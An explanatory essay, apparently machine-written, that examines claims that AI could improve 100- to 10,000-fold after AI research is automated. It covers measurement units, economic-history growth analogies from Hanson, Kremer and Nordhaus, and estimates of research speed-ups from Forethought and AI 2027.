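# Could AI improve 100-fold to 10,000-fold after a threshold? The arguments and how the size of the gain is estimated

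## What does "100 times more capable" measure?

Some forecasters argue that AI could improve by a factor of 100 to 10,000 soon after it becomes able to do AI research on its own, and that progress would then level off. The argument rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumed this step can repeat, with each machine designing a better successor.

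Economists have since questioned Good's certainty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if a scarce input such as computing power holds back the rest of the loop. Good also didn't say how large the explosion would be, and current authors use the term for different things. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A 1,000-fold gain is finite, so it fits only the second definition.

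Most versions of the argument place the threshold at full automation, when AI systems can do all the work of the human researchers at an AI company. They also focus on software, meaning everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model. A practical reason for this focus, according to Chan and colleagues, is that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

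### Labour, pace and capability

A figure such as "100 times" may refer to the amount of research work, the speed of progress or the level of capability AI reaches. These quantities can differ enormously in the same scenario.

The labour multiplier is how many times more research labour is available once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the multiplier would be somewhere around 1,000. Full automation could also produce a much lower or higher multiplier, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones. The research organisation Forethought had to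 choose a value to model what happens next. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which gives a multiplier of 900.

The pace multiplier is the number of times faster AI improves than it did in a stated earlier period. Forethought's central estimate is that 900 times the labour would make software progress about 8 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. The pace rises much less than the labour because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and share the same computing power for experiments. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computing power, and its model then holds computing power constant. On those assumptions, software progress that is 8 times faster makes overall AI progress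 only 4 times faster.

The capability gain is the factor by which the level of AI rises over some period, measured in a stated unit. The usual unit is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cunningham and colleagues define an algorithm's efficiency as the inverse of the training compute it needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has risen tenfold. A developer who adopts that method and also trains with ten times as much computing power has 100 times the effective compute.

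The total gain depends on how fast AI progresses and for how long. Suppose that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. If AI progresses *m* times as fast for *t* years, the gain is a factor of 10^(*m* × *t*).

Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers has been growing its effective compute at this normal rate. It then deploys AI systems that do the work of 100,000 researchers, so the labour multiplier is 100. Progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still compete for the same chips. After three months the company has made one normal year of progress, a tenfold gain. The gain reaches 100 times after six months and 10,000 times after a year, while the pace multiplier stays at 4.

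The same company could have reached a 100-fold gain without automation by continuing at the normal rate for two years. A pace multiplier of 100 would mean a normal year of progress in less than four days, but the total gain would be only tenfold if software then reached its limit.

### Two meanings of "inflection point"

In everyday speech and in much discussion of AI, an inflection point is a threshold after which progress speeds up. In mathematics, it is a point where a curve changes the direction it bends. On an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out, growth starts to slow at this point.

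The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which Ord writes as d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *A* is the level of AI, *k* sets the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While *A* is small, the subtracted term has little effect and growth is nearly exponential. The slope is steepest at the inflection point, where *A* equals *K*/2, and after that each month adds less than the month before. Only one doubling is left at the inflection point. In a 1,000-fold rise to the ceiling, about nine of the ten doublings have happened by then.

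The two meanings of "inflection point" refer to opposite ends of the process. Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI takes over research, continue for a while at a fast exponential rate, and reach its mathematical inflection point only as it nears the plateau. "Threshold" is therefore the safer word for the point where growth begins to accelerate.

### How large are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times?

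Forethought estimates that effective compute in AI development has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold to 10,000-fold gain equals two to four years of ordinary progress.

| Capability gain | Orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | Doublings | Years at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 times | 4 | 13.3 | 4 |

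The tenfold rate is a round number, and it may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year for pretraining, the long initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and either 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Multiplying the growth in computing power by the growth in efficiency gives 12-fold to 50-fold growth a year. A 1,000-fold gain would take about 33 months at the lowest of these rates and 21 months at the highest.

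The last column of the table also assumes that hardware keeps growing. If software alone supplied the gain, improving threefold a year, a 1,000-fold gain would take a little over six years. Forethought's model assumes the same ratio, in which three years of overall AI progress take six years of software progress when computing power stands still. A forecast of a 1,000-fold gain in one year on fixed hardware therefore implies that software will advance about six times as fast as it has recently.

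### Gains of this size have already happened

One example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on what is measured. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites two analyses of the same history. Parker Whitfill found that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster. This figure measures time rather than computation, so it includes gains from techniques that let a given chip calculate faster, such as arithmetic with fewer digits. Hans Gundlach found that the cost fell about 75-fold. Both analysts agree that the number of calculations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold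 a year, which compounds to between 27- and 41-fold over seven years.

Part of that history comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR credits about 21-fold of the 31-fold to ideas it classes as shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library. In a later note, based partly on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement takes around 16 hours of human labour. If that rate held, another doubling would take about 70 such steps and 1,100 hours. However, the model in the contest is tiny by current standards, and some of the tricks that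 speed up its training may not work on large models.

Prices have fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That drop was unusually steep. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that prices fell by an average of 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

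The price of a given level of AI performance can fall without the software improving. Roodman and Bye find that this price falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium when a level is new, until competition removes it. The cheaper model is also no more capable on the test, because the comparison holds the score fixed. But lower running costs let a fixed budget buy more work, and after full automation this would directly increase the labour multiplier. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency improvements would then expand the automated research workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

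Gains of several hundredfold already occur within a few years, so most of the disagreement is about how quickly such a gain could come once AI does the research, and whether it could come without the hardware growth that has accompanied progress so far. The answers depend in part on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

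### Capability has no agreed scale

Capability has no natural unit, so "100 times more capable" is less clear than 100 times as many researchers, months or arithmetic operations, which can all be counted. Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is, and therefore about which abilities should count and how much weight each should have. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how far apart they are.

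Ord's example is chess. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means 100 to one. If a chess program gains 50 points every year, its Elo rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third each year and are 100 times better after 16 years. A program that goes from 2,000 to 2,800 points is 40% better by Elo rating and 100 times better by odds, and nothing about chess determines which measure is right.

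Reliability raises the same problem. Engineers often measure how long a system runs between failures, and Ord contrasts this with the percentage of answers it gets right. An AI system that improves from 99% to 99.99% correct goes from one mistake in 100 answers to one in 10,000. It works 100 times as long between mistakes, but its success rate rises by less than one percentage point.

Even in serious work, the choice of scale can produce absurd-looking numbers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. For mathematical convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of that score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so on this scale it is almost nine million times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues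 also estimate how the index rises with training compute, and by that estimate the same 16 points correspond to about a 12-fold increase in effective compute. Their test for whether progress will accelerate gives the same answer under either scale, but the number in a headline about "times more capable" would depend on which scale was used.

Forecasters rely on effective compute because it avoids much of this trouble. However, it measures resources and efficiency, and how much a given increase improves ability is a separate empirical question. Ord notes that several recent models of an intelligence explosion really describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend part of their effort on making their successors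 more intelligent.

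## Does economic history suggest a jump of this size?

One argument for a large and sudden speed-up doesn't depend on any theory of AI. The world economy grew more than a hundred times faster after people took up farming, and its growth sped up greatly again with the Industrial Revolution, so perhaps it could speed up a third time.

### Hanson's growth modes

In the 2000 revision of his 1998 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson assembled 54 estimates of world output from two million BC onwards and fitted a curve made of three "growth modes": foraging, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubles at a constant interval.

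Hanson joined each old mode to the new one with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the sizes of the two modes and *a* sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. At *a* = 1 the two sizes add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. On this fit the industrial transition is still under way. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the curve implies that this interval will eventually shrink to 6.3 years.

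Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode would be if it sped up growth as much as an earlier one did. For comparison, he also included the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. The last column below divides 6.3 years (329 weeks) by each speed-up.

| Transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
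|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to foraging | 34 million years | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
| Foraging to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson's own figures are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, and the small difference comes from rounding. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 70 million-fold in a year.

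Hanson retold the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with rounder numbers. Foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, farmers every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years, so he put the two speed-ups at about 250-fold and 60-fold, though the first is actually 278-fold. He concluded that the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The published range fits the older 6.3-year figure much better. The difference matters because an economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold.

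### Kremer's continuous acceleration

The same history can also be read as growth without jumps. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and technology grows at a rate *g* × *p*, where *p* is population and *g* is research productivity per person.

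Kremer's second assumption comes from Malthus. For most of history, better technology fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before, so population could grow only as fast as technology allowed. If output is *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a number below 1, the two assumptions together give

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*).

In other words, the growth rate is proportional to population. Kremer tested this on 37 periods since one million BC. In the best-fitting line, population grew by 0.524% a year for every billion people, and the line explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. For 1930, when there were just under two billion people, it gives growth of 1.04% a year. Actual growth over the following decade was 1.08% a year.

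If the growth rate is proportional to size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so growth speeds up continuously. In Kremer's table, population rose from 4 million to 900 million between 10,000 BC and 1800, a factor of 225, and its annual growth rate rose by a factor of 128. That is a speed-up of the size Hanson found, but it accumulated over nearly 12,000 years. Kremer also looked for a break in the relationship at 1800 and found none in the full data, though one appears if the data stop at 1960.

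One of his tests used the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, everyone had died out. This ranking matches the order by land area, and the chance of five regions falling in that order by luck is 1 in 120. The model is less accurate at predicting population density. When calibrated to the Old World, it gives the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, against an estimated 0.36.

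Forecasters who accept Hanson's reading can apply the typical size of past jumps to the future. On Kremer's reading, there is no typical jump, and the speed-up depends on how much the number of inventors rises.

Kremer's account also explains why the acceleration stopped. Once people became rich enough, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced proportionally more inventors. The line that worked for 1930 gives population growth of 2.3% a year for 1980, but actual growth was 1.8% and falling. In 1960, three electrical engineers extrapolated a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

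AI could restart the loop, because a richer economy can build more computers even if its people don't have more children. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. This is a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't imply a 100-fold gain in particular.

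### How much can two transitions tell us?

Hanson bases his forecast on two economic transitions and a third, in the size of animal brains, that he acknowledges isn't directly comparable. He assumes that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution. Even if that is right, the next draw has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore greatly understates the uncertainty, and it also depends on there being another transition.

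The estimate also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Hanson tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fitted almost as well as the three-mode curve he prefers, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. That version splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps, one that made growth about 15 times faster and another that made it about 4 times faster. The next doubling time could then be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, compared with 15 years today, which would make growth about 300, 150, 15 or 4 times faster. An early announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), had given a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time.

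Dates are even less certain. Hanson's method puts the next transition anywhere from 1963 to 2162, depending on the curve and on which earlier mode serves as the guide. He checked the three-mode curve by refitting it to data that ended in 1900. The industrial doubling time changed only from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but the date at which industry overtakes the older mode moved from 2020 to about 2060.

The population data are also sparse. Hanson's foraging era rests on a handful of estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million some 750,000 years ago and 4 million in 10,000 BC. These are too few to show whether growth was steady in between. Kremer and Hanson both relied heavily on figures compiled by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, so their results are not independent of each other. McEvedy and Jones implied that a few of their early numbers were guesses, writing that they "haven't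 just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

The modern figures in the series have problems too. Hanson took his output figures from DeLong (1998), who multiplied growth in output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods. DeLong called this step somewhat arbitrary, and it adds two doublings to an industrial era in which Hanson counts only about ten.

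Recent growth fits neither reading well. Hanson notes that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, as expected within a single growth mode but not under continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020) fitted a continuous model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. Most of history fell close to the middle of the model's range, but the surge of the nineteenth century and the stability of recent decades did not. The model's median date for an explosion was 2047, which Roodman considers implausible.

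Hanson's preferred curve also fits the same decades poorly. It gives the old and new modes equal weight around 2020, so the economy should then grow at the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year, and double in 12 or 13 years. But world output took about 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman. The comparison is rough, since DeLong's series includes that extra allowance for new goods. Still, growth does not appear to be speeding up towards a six-year doubling time.

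Hanson doesn't claim that the pattern must continue. He argues that few other guides exist and that "it strikes me as pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". He adds that a forecast of industrial growth rates would have sounded just as absurd to a farmer. In a later abstract of his paper, he is more cautious than in the May 2000 version, writing that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

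### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics might show signs of a new mode before it arrived. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) worked out which signs to look for and checked for them in US data. He defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

In his model, growth depends on how easily businesses can replace labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, as that capital gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the share of income that goes to information capital shrinks as its price falls, and slow-growing labour eventually holds back the whole economy. If it is above 1, that share rises towards 100%. Almost all output then comes from information capital producing more information capital, and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital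 that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth took off after about 70 years.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed, but the singularity is about 100 years away |
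| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising | Passed, but the singularity is more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Failed |

Nordhaus concluded in a 2021 journal article that the singularity is not near. Hanson had responded to an earlier draft, which had a slightly different list of tests, in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. He agreed that the data rejected four of the six predictions, but noted that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity and challenged others to find a simple one that fitted better.

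I find that a fair reply, and Hanson's own curve suggests a further problem with the tests.

He simulated a new mode that arrives as gradually as industry did and first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth is less than 0.4% above its previous rate in 2040 and 6% above it in 2041 (4.24% instead of 4%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040. Such a transition would hardly show up in statistics that end in 2014, so Nordhaus's results are much stronger evidence against a slow approach than against a sudden one.

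The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this kind of test every month. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Of its 12 indicators, six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity, and four gave mild evidence. The two that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were continuing long upward trends, which the lab's method counts as evidence. The lab dropped Nordhaus's capital-to-output test because rapid automation could eventually push that ratio down, which makes one of his three failed tests weaker evidence against a singularity.

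### From the economy to AI

Taken at face value, the historical argument gives a pace multiplier for the whole economy of about 60 to 250, or 4 to 300 if Hanson's other curve is included. It doesn't give a usable date, and a pattern in growth rates isn't enough to determine what would cause the next change. In 2008, Hanson suggested that the cause might be machines that could do most human mental work, and he supported this with separate arguments about how cheaply and quickly they could be copied.

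Economic history also doesn't provide an estimate of the capability gain. World output grew about 480-fold in Hanson's foraging era and 190-fold in his farming era. These figures measure how much the economy grew before a faster mode of growth replaced the old one. They are similar in size to a gain of 100 to 1,000 times, but they don't measure how far a technology can improve before it levels off.

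Even the pace multiplier for economic growth doesn't apply to AI progress. Hanson notes that his forecast depends only on machines being able to do most important mental tasks, not on how fast machine intelligence improves. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute already doubles every 3.6 months, about 50 times as fast as an economy that doubles every 15 years. If AI came to do most of the world's work and output grew as fast as effective compute, economic growth could become about 50 times faster without any acceleration in AI progress.

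## How much faster would fully automated AI research go?

The pace of AI progress would jump as soon as AI took over the research, even before that research produced better AI. The size of this first jump depends on how much research labour AI can do on a company's existing hardware and how much extra progress that labour brings.

### How many AI researchers could existing hardware run?

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chan and colleagues use tokens to count AI researchers. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's workday. The number of researchers is then

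10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per workday) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer tokens per workday, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. In a company with 2,000 human researchers, 20 million AI researchers would mean a labour multiplier of 10,000, and the range would be 1,000 to 100,000.

If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much computing power to run as today's systems, the same hardware could run only 200,000 researchers. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers.

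In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), written to support the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar number with a much smaller share of the hardware. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. They project that OpenBrain will have the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. With 5% of this computing power, it could run 200,000 AI researchers, each writing about 400 tokens a second, or 7 trillion tokens a day together. They equate this workforce to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans. Working around the clock, those agents would complete 4.5 million eight-hour human workdays every day.

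### From 900 times the labour to 15 times the pace

Forethought's labour multiplier of 900, from 30 AI systems per researcher that each think 30 times as fast, is slightly below the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range. To estimate how much faster software would then improve, Forethought uses a simple economic formula:

pace of software progress ∝ (*speed* × *copies*^0.6)^0.5 × *experiment compute*^0.5

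The two exponents of 0.5 give labour and experiment compute equal weight, so a company has to quadruple its labour to double its pace. The exponent of 0.6 is a penalty for working in parallel. It means that twice as many researchers provide only about 1.5 times as much useful labour. Experiment compute stays fixed, so the speed-up from automation is

30^0.5 × 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 5.5 × 2.8 ≈ 15.

If half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, and that growth continues at its old rate, overall progress becomes (15 + 1) / 2 = 8 times as fast. Forethought's central estimate is also 8 times, but for software progress alone.

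The same 900 times can produce quite different speed-ups, because the formula rewards speed more than numbers.

| Replacement for each human researcher | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 900 AI systems at human speed | 8 times |
| 30 AI systems at 30 times human speed | 15 times |
| 1 AI system at 900 times human speed | 30 times |

Running the formula backwards shows how much labour a given pace requires.

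| Target pace of software progress | Faster thinking alone | More copies alone | Both in equal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 times | 2,200 times | 18 times each |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times | 316 times each |
| 1,000 times | 1 million times | 10 billion times | 5,600 times each |

A company with 2,000 researchers would need more than 9 billion human-speed AI systems to make software progress 100 times as fast. That is over 400 times Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI. Making each system think faster would be more efficient, but hardware limits how fast a single model can write, so extra hardware mostly lets a company run more copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect specialised chips to run a small number of AI researchers at up to 2,000 tokens a second, only five times the speed of the rest.

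By the same arithmetic, the pace of research depends only weakly on the number of AI researchers. If they all work at human speed, increasing the labour multiplier from 1,000 to 100,000 only quadruples the pace, from 8 times to 32 times.

One way to check the exponents is to imagine a smaller or slower workforce instead. Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked ten times slower. Under Forethought's formula, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth would halve the pace of software progress, and making them all ten times slower would reduce it to about a third. Anyone who expects a bigger slowdown than that has a reason to expect a bigger speedup from automation too. But adding researchers may speed up progress less than removing them would slow it, because a growing workforce has to move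 on to less promising ideas.

The formula is also being used far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Chan and colleagues note that models of this kind have a track record only at growth rates of a few per cent a year. With infinite labour, the formula gives infinitely fast progress, which is impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence. It also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce experiment compute. If labour is a weaker substitute than that, the first jump would be smaller.

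### Why copies count for less than speed

A faster researcher finishes every step of a project sooner, including steps that depend on earlier results. Extra researchers help only with steps that can be done at the same time, and they may duplicate one another's work. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one AI researcher warned that extra researchers might "just create more work for each other", for instance by having to review each other's code. Human software teams can slow down for this reason as they add engineers.

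AI copies might also share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland make what they call a wild guess that this would reduce the pace of research to between 0.28 and 0.95 times what it would otherwise be.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still see plenty of work for the extra copies, which could watch every experiment as it runs and stop it once the next one looks more valuable. The copies could also check each design for errors, debate the results, and work on theory or other topics that need little computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many researchers would make progress 3 times as fast, with a range from 1.5 to 6. That is close to the formula's 2.8, although their estimate comes from brainstorming.

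AI systems might also coordinate better than people do. Another interviewee thought companies lose a lot to poor communication and to teams pursuing their own interests, and that a workforce of AI systems might avoid much of this. But even perfect coordination has a limited effect in Forethought's formula. With no penalty for parallel work, 900 times the labour would make software progress 30 times as fast instead of 15 times.

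### What AI researchers expect

A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, which can offset some of the gain in speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers to estimate the size of this effect. The median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power, and the answers ranged from 20% to 100%.

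Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought researchers at leading AI companies depend more on computing power. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 22%. Thinking 30 times as fast at 22% effectiveness gives about 7 times the pace, and extra copies triple this to 21 times.

Forethought also lists 21 times as the result of this survey, but it describes the answer as 40% slower progress, while the calculation uses progress 40% as fast. With the poll's original figure of 60% as fast, the same method gives a speed-up of about 42 times. Forethought's own formula implies a larger slowdown than either figure, with a tenth of the computing power cutting the pace to 32%.

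Forethought asked about automation more directly. In March 2024, it interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a hypothetical company with the same 900-fold increase in labour. The AI workers would have their own hardware, and the computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewees estimated how long the company would take to make several years of normal progress.

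| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then about 3 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 times |

The geometric mean, the usual average for multiples, is about 5 times. Forethought doubles this to 10 times for software alone. Researchers 4 and 5 agree that progress would be much faster. They disagree about whether it would then slow down or speed up, which depends on how strong the feedback is.

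Most of the five thought the time and computing power needed for experiments would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't help enormously. They disagreed most about how much AI could improve the choice and design of experiments. One thought near-perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI workforce that picked more of those could gain a lot.

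The interviewers also asked about separate sources of improvement: experiments without bugs, better designs, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips. Combining these answers gives a mean speedup of 14 times for overall progress, or 28 times for software. Researcher 3's answers multiply to at least 400 times, but their direct estimate was 20 times. Researcher 5's multiply to at most 1.5 times, below their direct estimate of at least 3 times.

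The direct answers seem more reliable because the separate sources of gain overlap. For example, some interviewees counted a badly chosen research question as a kind of bug, so fixing bugs and improving designs would partly be the same gain. Many of the separate answers also covered only the experimental part of a project. Even the direct answers come from only five people in the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

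### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

The highest estimate in Forethought's list is a 417-fold speed-up, for the "superhuman AI researcher" in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who calculated it, thought it was too high and forecast a 25-fold speed-up instead.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation starts with a less capable system, the "superhuman coder". It can write the code for experiments as well as an AI company's best engineer and 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers. Humans still choose most of the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but that research as a whole would speed up much less because the experiments would still take time to run.

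Most of the gain would come from using chips better. If a company gave all its chips to one team today, many of the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could start its next experiment almost immediately, so the company could concentrate its computing power on its most urgent project. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a range for each effect and multiplied the ranges together. For the superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments, they added further gains.

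| Source of the speed-up | Superhuman coder | Further gain from a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Learning more from each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
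| Choosing experiments better by thinking more | – | 2 to 8 |
| Choosing experiments better through greater skill | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| **Combined speed-up of software progress** | **5.8, rounded down to 5** | **417, including the coder's 5** |

Because this estimate multiplies so many guesses, errors in them can compound. If each of the seven further gains were 30% smaller, the total would fall from 417 to about 34.

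Kokotajlo and Lifland trust two other methods more. One takes the 21-fold speedup from the poll on computing power and adjusts it for skill, because a superhuman AI researcher is as good as the company's best researcher, not just its average one. They asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Since real companies already employ some of the best researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.5 times. After a deduction for shared blind spots, the result was a 26-fold speedup.

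The other method starts from the interviewees' direct answer of 5 times, doubles it to isolate software, and multiplies by the same 2.5 to get about 24 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results were so close. However, both results use the 2.5 that came from the same eight friends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

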